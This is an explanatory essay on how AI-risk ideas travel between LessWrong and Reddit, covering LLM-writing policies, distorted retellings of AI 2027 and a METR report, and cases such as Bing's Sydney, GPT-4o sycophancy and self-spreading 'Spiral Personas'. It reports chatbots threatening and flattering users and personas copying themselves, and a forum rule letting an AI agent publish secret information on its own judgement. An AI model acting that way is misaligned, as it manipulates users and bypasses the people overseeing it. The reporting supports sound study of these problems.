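| In a newcomer's first post | No AI text at all | Must be in labelled blocks, and a post made mostly of these will probably fail review |
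| To edit an established member's text | Allowed if the member checks and vouches for everything | No label for light editing, labelled block for heavy editing |
| To write a draft that an established member then edits | Allowed if the member adds significant value | Labelled block |
| To find facts, arguments or examples | Allowed | Allowed without a label if a human writes the text |

Under the 2025 policy, members who used AI for writing were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on newcomers and very inconsistently on everyone else.

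The 2026 policy instead puts LLM text in its own visible block, labeled with the model's name. An automatic detector scores the rest of the post and rejects the post if the score is too high. The check now applies to established members as well as newcomers, and the team has lowered the score needed for rejection.

One part of the 2025 policy that is still in force addresses AI agents directly. An agent can normally post only with a human who puts real thought into the text and vouches for it. But an agent may post alone if it has little-known information and good reason to think that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely. This applies even if somebody would prefer to keep the information secret. One member said it felt strange to read a rule meant for somebody else and realise they could skip it.

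### Whether LLM text is testimony

The 2026 policy relies on an argument from an essay called *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. It goes roughly like this:

1. When people read each other's words, they care at least as much about the thinking behind them.
2. As of 2025, LLM text has no such thinking behind it.
3. It therefore can't do the job that a person's words do.
4. So people shouldn't share it as though somebody had written it.

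The second step is the most controversial, since it depends on what goes on inside an LLM. The moderator who announced the policy thought the conclusion held without it, because it is enough that the poster didn't write the text. If a reader asks why the poster is so confident about a claim, the poster may reread the sentence, realise that the LLM wrote it, and find that they aren't confident at all. An LLM that only edits can cause the same problem by turning "I suspect" into "it is likely", which is a serious fault on a site where members are supposed to say how sure they are.

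A second moderator worried less about false statements of belief than about text that nobody has judged worth reading, which an LLM can produce in any quantity. In their view, people who post something also vouch that each sentence is worth reading.

Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, quickly objected to the policy. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He understood the policy to require labeling several of his popular posts as LLM output, which readers would take as a sign to skip them. He suggested that authors choose from a range of labels for how much an LLM had contributed.

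The site's lead administrator, Oliver Habryka, replied that a label such as "50% AI written" would hardly help. LessWrong posts are full of remarks like "I was surprised by X", and a reader needs to know whether anyone really was surprised. Nanda then proposed stating that he stood by a post as much as if he had written every word. Habryka didn't trust people to judge this correctly. He had seen high-karma members get it wrong too, though less often than newcomers.

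They settled most of it by agreeing that dictation with light editing doesn't need a label. Nanda's posts had also scored zero on the detector. But the agreement made the rule harder to understand, because his way of working had seemed to fall under the written definition of LLM output. Another critic complained that the real rule was the detector, along with Habryka's own sense of what an LLM had written.

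Other members had more personal reasons to object. One described Claude, Anthropic's model, as 40–50% of their thinking process. A comment they wrote with Claude's help got 13 upvotes, while one they wrote without it in the same discussion got 1. A single pair of comments proves very little, but the difference gave this person an understandable reason to keep using Claude.

Soon after the 2026 change, a member posted a longer criticism, arguing that LLMs help non-native English speakers. The member also argued that honest members would obey the rule while others ignored it, leaving the site with a larger share of posts from rule-breakers. Habryka called this confused, since the new policy was "almost strictly more permissive" than the old one. He was right about the written rules, because an established member could now publish a whole section written by an LLM if they labelled it. But the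 site had become stricter for members who had quietly ignored the old rules, because they now faced a detector.

The testimony argument is strongest for claims that depend on the writer, such as what surprised them, how sure they are, or what they saw in an experiment. It is much weaker for proofs and code, which readers can check regardless of who wrote them. The moderators exempted code but not arguments, and one member warned that this would push people who use LLMs to do alignment research to publish elsewhere. Besides doing good research, they would have to persuade readers to look past the label. Habryka's evidence is the list of rejected posts. Even a new member who wrote *A letter to the Editor* about the rule's awkward edge cases supported its basic purpose after seeing how many posts the moderators had rejected under it.

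### LLM text on AI subreddits

Subreddits make their own rules on LLM-written posts, and *AI Rules?* (2024), a study of these rules, found that communities' concerns varied with their purpose. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a community for people who love chatbots, is one of the stricter ones. It has perhaps the most precise rule of any AI subreddit, requiring at least 95% human writing.

r/ControlProblem's rules at the end of 2024 prohibited "random ML model outputs". Even so, one post from the time contained a long list of signs that an AI might be secretly taking over, which its author said Claude had refined. The author was a filmmaker who wanted ideas for a realistic screenplay. Under LessWrong's March 2025 policy, a first-time writer couldn't have included the list, but on r/ControlProblem it worked well enough as a way to start a conversation.

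r/LocalLLaMA has had trouble enforcing a similar rule. A user there complained that a new rule on low-quality AI-written posts had helped for a while, but that "slop posts" had then overwhelmed the subreddit, according to a short summary, *Reddit Users Complain About Low-Quality AI Posts in r/LocalLLaMA Subreddit*. This is only one person's complaint. Still, it comes from a community that knows LLMs well, so familiarity with the technology doesn't seem to be much of a defence.

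Other Reddit moderators share the worry, and some told Cornell University researchers that AI would "squeeze some of the humanity out" of the site, according to TechCentral.ie. In April 2026, r/programming went further and temporarily banned all content related to LLMs, including human-written posts about them, a policy that would hardly work for a subreddit about AI.

r/singularity and r/ChatGPT don't appear to have anything as detailed as LessWrong's policy. On r/ChatGPT a rule of that kind would also be awkward, because so many people go there to show each other what the chatbot wrote. A screenshot does at least make clear which words are the machine's, which is also the purpose of LessWrong's labelled blocks. The harder cases are posts in which someone describes their own experience in words an LLM chose. r/ChatGPT has many personal stories of that sort, and readers there have no labels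 to tell them who wrote what.

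## How research ideas reach general communities and what changes on the way

An argument that starts on LessWrong can reach r/singularity directly, when somebody posts a link to it, or through several people. For example, a newsletter writer might summarise a long post, a journalist might quote the newsletter, and a Reddit user might post a screenshot of the journalist's headline. Each of them has to shorten the argument, and its conditions and uncertainty are usually the easiest things to cut.

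### The routes

A direct link loses the least, because readers can see the whole post and the objections underneath it. It also takes the most effort to read, since a LessWrong post may run to thousands of words and assume familiarity with the Sequences. There doesn't seem to be a good count of how often Reddit users link to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Even an accurate count would miss screenshots and people who repeat an idea without knowing where it came from.

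Explainers are for people who won't read the original. Robert Miles, a British YouTuber, has made videos on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and he started AISafety.info, which answers common questions about AI risk. The YouTube channel Rational Animations turns essays, including some from LessWrong, into cartoons. A video can spend ten minutes on one argument, so it often keeps the reasoning, but viewers don't see the comments that disputed the essay.

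Podcasts have room for hedging, and books have even more, but far more people see a book's title than read the book. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out the book's condition that "it" means a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods and understanding.

News reports and newsletters can bring a new finding to the public on the day it comes out. Opinions about researchers also spread, such as the "doomer" label, which MistakeNotOk6203 of r/singularity had encountered.

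### Five kinds of distortion

A distortion is a change to a claim, or to how confidently it is stated, as people retell it. The examples in this table are made up.

| Kind of distortion | Original | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| A condition disappears | An AI that cares only about some future result would have a reason to avoid being turned off. | AI will refuse to be turned off. |
| A probability becomes a prediction | I put 60% on human-level AI by the end of 2030. | Expert says human-level AI will arrive by 2030. |
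| People take an illustration literally | Imagine a machine that wants only paperclips. | Somebody's paperclip factory could end the world. |
| A term changes meaning | This model is badly aligned, because it hides its real goal. | This model is badly aligned, because it swears. |
| Some members' idea becomes everyone's belief | One member argued this and most replies disagreed. | LessWrong believes this. |

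A retelling can leave things out without distorting the idea. A useful test is whether someone who believed the retelling would disagree with the original author about anything. A newcomer who remembers only that most goals give a machine some reason to stay switched on still has the main point of instrumental convergence, without the mathematics or the exceptions.

### The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary, capable AI whose single objective is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including the resources people need to live. The story is usually about careless instructions. Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, describes it as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI.

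Yudkowsky described such a machine on a mailing list in March 2003, and has since complained that the popular version misses his point. In the version he says he intended, people try to give a superintelligence a good goal rather than asking it for paperclips, but they fail so completely that its goal looks random to them. It happens to value a tiny molecular shape that resembles a paperclip above everything else.

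In the popular story, people specify the wrong goal, which alignment researchers would call a failure of outer alignment. Yudkowsky's story is about a failure of inner alignment, in which the system ends up with a different goal from the one people tried to give it.

The two stories need different answers. If the danger is a misunderstood order, a system that understands people better should be safer. The r/ControlProblem member who brought up Microsoft's Copilot made that argument, which is a reasonable reply to the popular version but not to Yudkowsky's, where the danger isn't a misunderstood order. The forum post *What to think of the Paperclip Maximizer thought experiment 21 years later?* calls the story dated because developers now train AI to predict text first, instead of directly training it to achieve specific goals. This doesn't address Yudkowsky's version either, because he was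 worried about what people get rather than what they specify.

Some people have also taken the illustration literally and concluded that the first human-level AI might appear in a paperclip factory. LessWrong's wiki now calls the idea a "squiggle maximizer" to prevent both misunderstandings, though "paperclip maximizer" is still better known.

Yudkowsky's complaint is only partly fair. Bostrom also used the example in a 2003 conference paper, where programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. He presented the paper that August but probably wrote it months earlier, so it isn't clear who thought of paperclips first. Bostrom's version is much closer to the popular one than Yudkowsky's, and someone who learned the story from him hasn't distorted anything.

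The popular version also keeps the two main ideas, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. One LessWrong member defended it as a good story for newcomers that nobody expects to come true in detail. Another thought the trouble came from always using the same example, and that a listener's misunderstandings of several different metaphors would tend to cancel out.

### Roko's basilisk

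In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko argued that a powerful future AI might have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but hadn't helped build it. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it would supposedly put a person at risk.

Yudkowsky had proposed that an ideal AI should pursue roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. According to *Roko's basilisk*, a page on the LessWrong wiki, Roko tried to use Yudkowsky's own theory of decision-making to argue against this proposal.

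Most members who replied objected that the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat, because once it existed, torturing people couldn't change whether they had helped. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, removed the post and banned discussion of the subject for several years.

The ban made the argument famous. According to *Roko's basilisk*, a history on another wiki, members called it "the Forbidden Post" for months. Its present name was first used in early 2011 and began to trend on Google in late 2012. In 2014 *Slate* ran "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", with a subtitle asking why "techno-futurists" were so freaked out. By 2018 the basilisk was celebrity news because it had brought Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together, as The Conversation explained in *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*.

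The number of frightened people also grew in retellings. The 2010 discussion, as quoted in IFLScience's *Roko’s Basilisk*, mentions one person at Yudkowsky's institute who had "terrible nightmares" about the idea. The Daily Omnivore's *Roko’s Basilisk* (2023) says Yudkowsky reported that "users" had nightmares and mental breakdowns. A later blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, calls the basilisk a "belief" and connects it to Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post thus treats an argument that most members rejected as a reason to distrust a book on a different subject.

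LessWrong is largely to blame for this. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that the ban gave members little chance to explain their views, so outsiders had to piece the story together from rumours and partial logs. They reasonably assumed that people don't ban arguments they think are silly. Yudkowsky later said on Reddit that his reaction had been foolish.

Some retellings were more careful. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) described the basilisk as a meme for mocking LessWrong and said it was unclear how seriously members had taken it. The critical wiki also fairly points out that long-standing members said they didn't accept the conclusion but believed several of the premises, such as that a superintelligent AI was possible.

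### AI 2027

In April 2025, a small group of forecasters published AI 2027, a detailed story about the near future. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. The story has two endings, and humanity survives in one of them.

News coverage simplified the AI 2027 story. The group behind the story, AI Futures Project, replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists several headlines the group considers misleading. *Inc* ran "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", and the *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

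Nobody in the group had predicted that, and even in the story, 2027 isn't the year people die. Scott Alexander, a co-author, summarized the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In his summary, AI could move against humans "as early as 2030", and only if it is misaligned. He answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the authors really expected things to move so fast.

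A story this detailed is also very unlikely to come true as written. If it contains ten events, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is about 11%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, said on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that he and his co-writers had wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He thought specific hypotheses were valuable even when unlikely.

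The press made a subtler mistake when the authors' forecasts changed, by comparing the mode of an old forecast with the median of a new one. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode), but his median, the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance, had already moved to 2028 before publication. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 13% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. A journalist who compares this forecaster's old mode with their new median will report a delay of over two years even if the forecast hasn't changed.

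The AI Futures Project accuses the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* of versions of this mistake. The articles also gave Kokotajlo credit for output from the group's new model that actually used Lifland's settings. These are the medians the two men gave for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work:

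| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts did get later, by two to four years. "Expert delays timeline" was roughly right about the direction but wrong about the expert's original forecast. It was also soon out of date, because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts back towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose the AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

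AI 2027 did much to invite the misreading, starting with the year in its title. Alexander wrote that the team had kept the story centred on 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, but also because it "would be annoying to change". A footnote explained that 2027 was no longer the median. Another author later thought it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between Kokotajlo's view and their own.

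eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* shows how hard this is to repair. It quotes Kokotajlo's correction that 2027 had never been a certainty, yet it still describes the authors as having predicted that their milestone would "likely" occur by 2027, and it calls the year a "central estimate". That sounds like a median, which is exactly what it wasn't.

### METR's report on Anthropic

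On 5 November 2026 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a report on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. A small team had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one that software can grade, such as a programming problem with tests, but much real work is less clearly defined.

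Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on METR's main measure, a combined score from many benchmarks, was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true value nearer 1.3 or 3.

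The Associated Press covered the report the same day. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This sentence omits the report's limit to well-specified tasks, and a reader could take it to mean that new models come out twice as often. The article later states the limit, explains the difference between well-specified and messy tasks, and adds that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, so anyone who read to the end was well informed.

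Many people on a subreddit won't read that far, because a link post may show little more than a headline and a preview. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) is a copy of the AP story, and its preview is a shortened version of the first sentence. The editors added "reportedly" to the headline, so readers got a warning about the source but not about the tasks.

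Other writers kept different parts of the finding:

| Retelling | Keeps the limit to well-specified tasks or benchmarks? | Gives a range? |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence of the AP story | No | No |
| Full AP story | Yes | No |
| EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), headline | Yes | No |
| Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* | Yes | Yes |
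| Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, opening summary | No | Yes |

Lorica's summary takes about two minutes to read, so a short summary doesn't have to lose much. Zvi Mowshowitz, a long-standing LessWrong writer with a large newsletter, left out the same condition in his summary as the AP did in its first sentence. He also called the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, although Bot Mutiny reports it as a looser statement about what wouldn't surprise METR. People who know the field well can drop qualifications too, perhaps because they assume their readers will supply them.

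The boldest claim came from a researcher, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who hadn't worked on the report or seen the unredacted version. The day after the report, she published a post about it, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), with the subtitle "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". A hurried reader could easily skip the "if" and "naive" and take this as a prediction that superintelligence will arrive by November 2027.

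Cotra also estimated how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the gains from better methods. If computing power grows at the old rate, doubling the overall pace means that methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3, since the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
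2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so the increase may now need to be about 10.

Each step is reasonable given its assumptions, and Cotra called the result very uncertain. The result is also close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally reported. But the steps magnify any error in the first number. With METR's alternative figure of 1.4 instead of 2, methods would need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and labour would need to roughly triple before the adjustment for harder discoveries. Someone who repeats "ten times faster" on Reddit probably leaves out the estimate the calculation started from.

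Discussion on LessWrong separated claims that other people had treated as one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguished the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that this automation will then lead to runaway progress. The METR report had strongly changed Davidson's mind about the first claim but only moderately about the second, because a shortage of computing power might still slow progress.

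METR had guessed that AI's help with research was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. A member called nostalgebraist questioned this in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread. The comment pointed out that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through problems before answering, and that nobody credited AI assistance then. Perhaps Anthropic had got the same benefit a year later. If so, a headline saying that progress is "twice as fast" "because of AI" would be right about the speed but largely wrong about the cause, and it would give readers no way to accept one claim without the other.

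That dispute is hard to settle because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even readers of a careful retelling therefore have to trust METR's judgement.

### Whose exaggeration it is

Research on health news suggests that many distortions start before a journalist is involved. In 2014 the psychologist Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the scientific papers they described and with 668 news stories about the same papers. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration and checked whether exaggeration was more common in the news stories when the press release also contained it.

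| Exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories if the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers went beyond the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation became a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A result in animals became one in humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study couldn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since some papers may be easier to overstate. It also covered health rather than AI. But journalists exaggerated relatively little when the press release was accurate, which suggests that researchers who want careful coverage should first make their own headlines accurate.

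Alignment researchers and AI companies don't always put their caveats in their titles. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has a title that seems to describe something already happening, but its opening paragraphs include the sentence "We are not there yet".

METR's best-known number is a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at 12 hours. Someone who hears this may well misread it as meaning that the model can work alone for 12 hours or reliably finish a 12-hour job. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which readers could see only by hovering over a dot on METR's chart.

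Transformer's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that METR chose the wrong headline result. METR considered the messier half of the tasks in the original study more like real work, and no model succeeded at those more than 30% of the time. A graph of that result would have attracted far less attention, according to the article. That is probably true, but it doesn't make the more popular graph wrong, and models have improved a great deal since the study.

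METR has acknowledged these limits. In a January note, METR (2026) explained that measuring the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. It also warned against speculating about time horizons of months or years, because its tasks are self-contained and most human projects that long involve working with other people. In the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post criticising the chart, someone replying from METR's side agreed that the intervals were large and suggested that the real fix was to present the uncertainty better.

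Readers increasingly get their summaries from LLMs, which can add distortions. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 LLM summaries of scientific texts with the originals. Most of the ten models tended to turn limited findings into general ones, even when asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of such a generalisation were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries as in human ones. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. News reports can contain the same kind of error. A model that changes "improved scores on well-specified tasks" to "improves twice as fast" leaves out the same condition that the AP left out of its first sentence.

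### Corrections

General-audience communities catch some errors. Members of r/LocalLLaMA, for example, test highly praised models themselves. Claims about what a philosopher meant in 2003 or what Anthropic's private data show are much harder to check, because readers would have to find the original sources, some of which may not be public.

Corrections also tend to arrive late. The AI Futures Project published its list of press errors about nine months after AI 2027. The group added a paragraph about uncertainty to the story's foreword and changed its forecasting website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default, so that future journalists would be less likely to confuse the two authors. Both changes help people who visit the site, but somebody who saw only a screenshot of the *Daily Mirror* headline on Reddit has no reason to go there.

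One reader of the group's correction suggested assigning fixed ranges to probability words, so that a word like "likely" would always mean the same thing. That might help a journalist who wants to be accurate but has no room for a table, as long as readers know the ranges.

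## Whether general communities shape research discussion

Ideas also travel from Reddit and Discord to people who study AI. The influence may be slight, as when a researcher uses someone's screenshot as an example, or strong enough to change a researcher's mind. This table lists four degrees of influence.

| Degree | What members of a general community do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying observations | Report what an AI system did | Researchers use the reports as data |
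| Supplying a technique | Find a new way to get something out of a system | Researchers adopt it and say where they got it |
| Putting a question on the agenda | Draw attention to something researchers were neglecting | Researchers start work on it and give the community's activity as a reason |
| Changing a conclusion by argument | Give reasons that researchers find convincing | A researcher drops a stated view and names the argument |

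A higher degree means the general community does more of the thinking. Its contribution isn't necessarily more important, since one good observation can matter more than a year of argument.

### Reports about Bing and GPT-4o

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days they posted conversations on Reddit and Twitter in which it called itself Sydney, insisted that the year was 2022, and threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. On 15 February the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger collected some of these conversations on LessWrong under the title "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned". Members then argued about the cause. Gwern Branwen suspected that Microsoft was using a version of GPT-4 that hadn't had the usual training on human feedback.

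This is a clear case of the first degree, because users had the conversations and people on LessWrong explained them. A higher degree would require research that wouldn't have begun without Bing. That is hard to show, because LessWrong members had been worrying about hostile AI for over a decade.

The GPT-4o case is similar. After an update in late April 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was praising almost anything they typed, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that its pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Zvi Mowshowitz gathered many of the users' examples in a post that also appeared on LessWrong.

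Academics have also used such complaints as data. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed posts from r/ChatGPT, which then had 11.2 million members and 2.3 million weekly visitors. The researchers chose the subreddit because it had far more posts about sycophancy than the other AI subreddits they looked at.

Researchers had already published on sycophancy by 2023, though, so the complaints didn't put it on the research agenda. They also had a plausible explanation, which was that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to give high ratings to answers they agree with. Users probably made the problem a higher priority for OpenAI, since the company promised to add tests for it. That comes close to the third degree, but the influence was on one company's product checks.

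Users' experiences can also lead to theoretical work. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how a flattering chatbot could lead even a perfectly rational user to a false belief. Its introduction cites almost 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left people very confident of outlandish ideas. Those cases came from newspapers and the Human Line Project, a support group, rather than from a subreddit.

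Zhu and colleagues describe online communities as "early-warning sensors" that often document harm well before developers or regulators acknowledge it. The Bing and GPT-4o cases both fit that description, but they are also cases in which the warnings proved correct. Reddit has many threads insisting that a chatbot became stupider overnight, and following up every one would leave a researcher little time for other work.

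### AI Dungeon and reasoning in steps

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story as the player goes along. In July 2020 its paid version began using GPT-3, which few people could otherwise try. GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic when players just asked for an answer, but some found that it did better when a character in the story explained the working step by step.

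Writing out intermediate steps helps a language model because it generates text a little at a time and can use what it has already written. To answer 17 × 6 directly, it has to produce the result in one go, but if it first writes that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, it only has to add those two numbers.

Researchers did notice experiments of this kind. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell's 2021 paper on prompting cited Twitter posts in which a hobbyist had prompted GPT-3 to work through problems in steps. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the method systematically and named it chain-of-thought prompting. It raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of school mathematics problems from about 18% to 57%.

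The players had found a technique, so this case reaches at least part of the second degree. It is less clear that Google's researchers got it from them. Wei and colleagues traced the idea to earlier academic work in which models wrote out their reasoning in words, and two groups can easily discover something this simple independently. A statement from the Google team that the players' posts had prompted their work would settle the question. The players' screenshots couldn't show how often the technique worked, because people tend to post the attempts that succeed.

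### *The Rise of Parasitic AI*

The best-documented case is *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong post by Adele Lopez from September 2025. Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were doing with users who had apparently become delusional. She looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. She had recorded 115 cases by the time she was answering comments on the post. The work took most of a month, and she did it by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the results.

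Lopez mostly found people posting on behalf of personas, rather than cases of psychosis. A persona was a character with its own name and personality that a chatbot had taken on in conversation with the person. The personas claimed to be self-aware and kept returning to the same themes, especially spirals, recursion and consciousness. Lopez called them Spiral Personas.

This is how she describes the course of a typical case in 2025:

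| Month | What happened |
|---|---|
| January to March | A few early cases appeared |
| April | Many users came to believe that they had "awakened" ChatGPT |
| May | They introduced their personas on Reddit, often with a long manifesto by the chatbot |
| June | They began projects, such as new subreddits or campaigns for AI rights |
| July | Chatbots wrote almost all of some users' posts |
| August | Activity fell, and some users went back to their old interests |

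Lopez warns that the timing varied a lot and that she put the stages in this order partly to tell the story clearly.

Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. A "seed" is a short prompt that brings out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot, and a "spore" is a record of one persona that lets a user restore it later or move it to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and about half produced something similar in character.

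She also used the timing to look for a cause. Many people blamed the late April update that made ChatGPT more flattering, but cases had already risen sharply at the start of the month. ChatGPT's ability to remember past conversations arrived on 10 April, which was also slightly too late unless OpenAI had been testing it on a large scale beforehand. She therefore mainly suspected a 27 March update to GPT-4o. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on dates from Reddit, where people may not post about an experience until weeks afterwards.

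Her list of risk factors is weaker because she gives no figures for how common any of them were, either in her cases or among other Reddit users. The list includes psychedelics, heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism.

### What the comments objected to

Lopez called a persona parasitic if it harmed its user and got them to spread more personas. She considered whether the personas were friends, parasites or enemies, and thought the harmful pattern had most likely emerged without anybody intending it.

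nostalgebraist, the member who later questioned the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, objected that the post said very little about what the users believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble will naturally try to help it, which looks more like misguided altruism than infection. nostalgebraist compared the post to a description of Christianity as an unusual kind of text that makes people copy it, with no mention of what Christians think is true.

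Another member replied that it was refreshing to see an analysis that covered how the ideas spread and left out the details of the beliefs. nostalgebraist answered that the two can't be separated, because the texts spread only when people choose to pass them on. Without an account of those choices, nobody could predict which text would spread next. That seems right. Lopez replied that she hadn't wanted to psychoanalyse strangers or expose them to hostile attention. She had the impression that many of them felt hopeful and important, as early members of a new era.

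A second critic asked what supported the claim that most cases were clearly parasitic. Lopez admitted that this was her own assessment and that she might have overstated it, and she edited the post. She guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 cases. If ChatGPT had about 800 million users, as one exchange in the comments assumed, that would be between one in 400,000 and one in 80,000 users. The guess is very rough because her method could find only people who posted in public.

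Other members disputed how new this was. Two essays from March 2025 had already discussed how personas might compete to spread. One commenter had made a meme in November 2022 about people selecting for personas that try to copy themselves by posting AI text online. Another had imagined a "memetic supervirus" ten years earlier. Lopez reworded the post to say that only the typical life cycle was new.

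The comments also include a long account by someone who had been through it. From April to about late June 2025, this person hardly ate or slept, felt invincible, and broke an arm skateboarding without feeling pain. They believed they had discovered an unknown kind of trance. Another member replied that it is textbook mania to think your mental state is unlike anything the world has seen. The first person compared their symptoms with those of mania and wrote "I stand corrected", though they still thought something else had also been going on.

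### What happened to the idea afterwards

Later studies provided some of the evidence Lopez couldn't get from Reddit. She had found very few full conversations, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses the chat logs themselves. One user in the study gave a chatbot a lot of text about AI consciousness and "emergence", much as Lopez's users did with their seeds and spores. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), testers talked to different models and recorded what they noticed. They saw GPT-4o claim to be conscious and reinforce delusions, while GPT-5 tended to calm the conversation. This fits Lopez's view that GPT-4o started most of the cases.

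In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas tried to derive predictions from the parasite comparison. He argued that the underlying pattern of ideas is what copies itself and that a persona is more like a symptom, so a persona could be sincerely kind even if the pattern behind it was harmful. He also borrowed the biological principle that a parasite tends to do less damage when it needs its host to stay healthy. A persona that depends on a long private relationship should therefore do fairly little harm. One that spreads by getting manifestos into the training data of future models could do much more, because it needs its user only until the text is online.

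Douglas expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, each suited to its own way of spreading. He wrote that if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. One commenter thought the theory had already failed a simpler test, since new cases seemed to have stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. On this view, the behaviour came from how OpenAI had trained one model, and the talk of seeds and spores added little to the explanation.

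*Persona self replication experiment* took an "awakened" persona from Reddit and tested whether it could move to another model. The researchers first trained a copy of GPT-4o to be receptive to the persona. They then let the persona decide, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, what a successor should learn. Finally, they trained an ordinary GPT-4o on fifty new conversations based on the persona's instructions.

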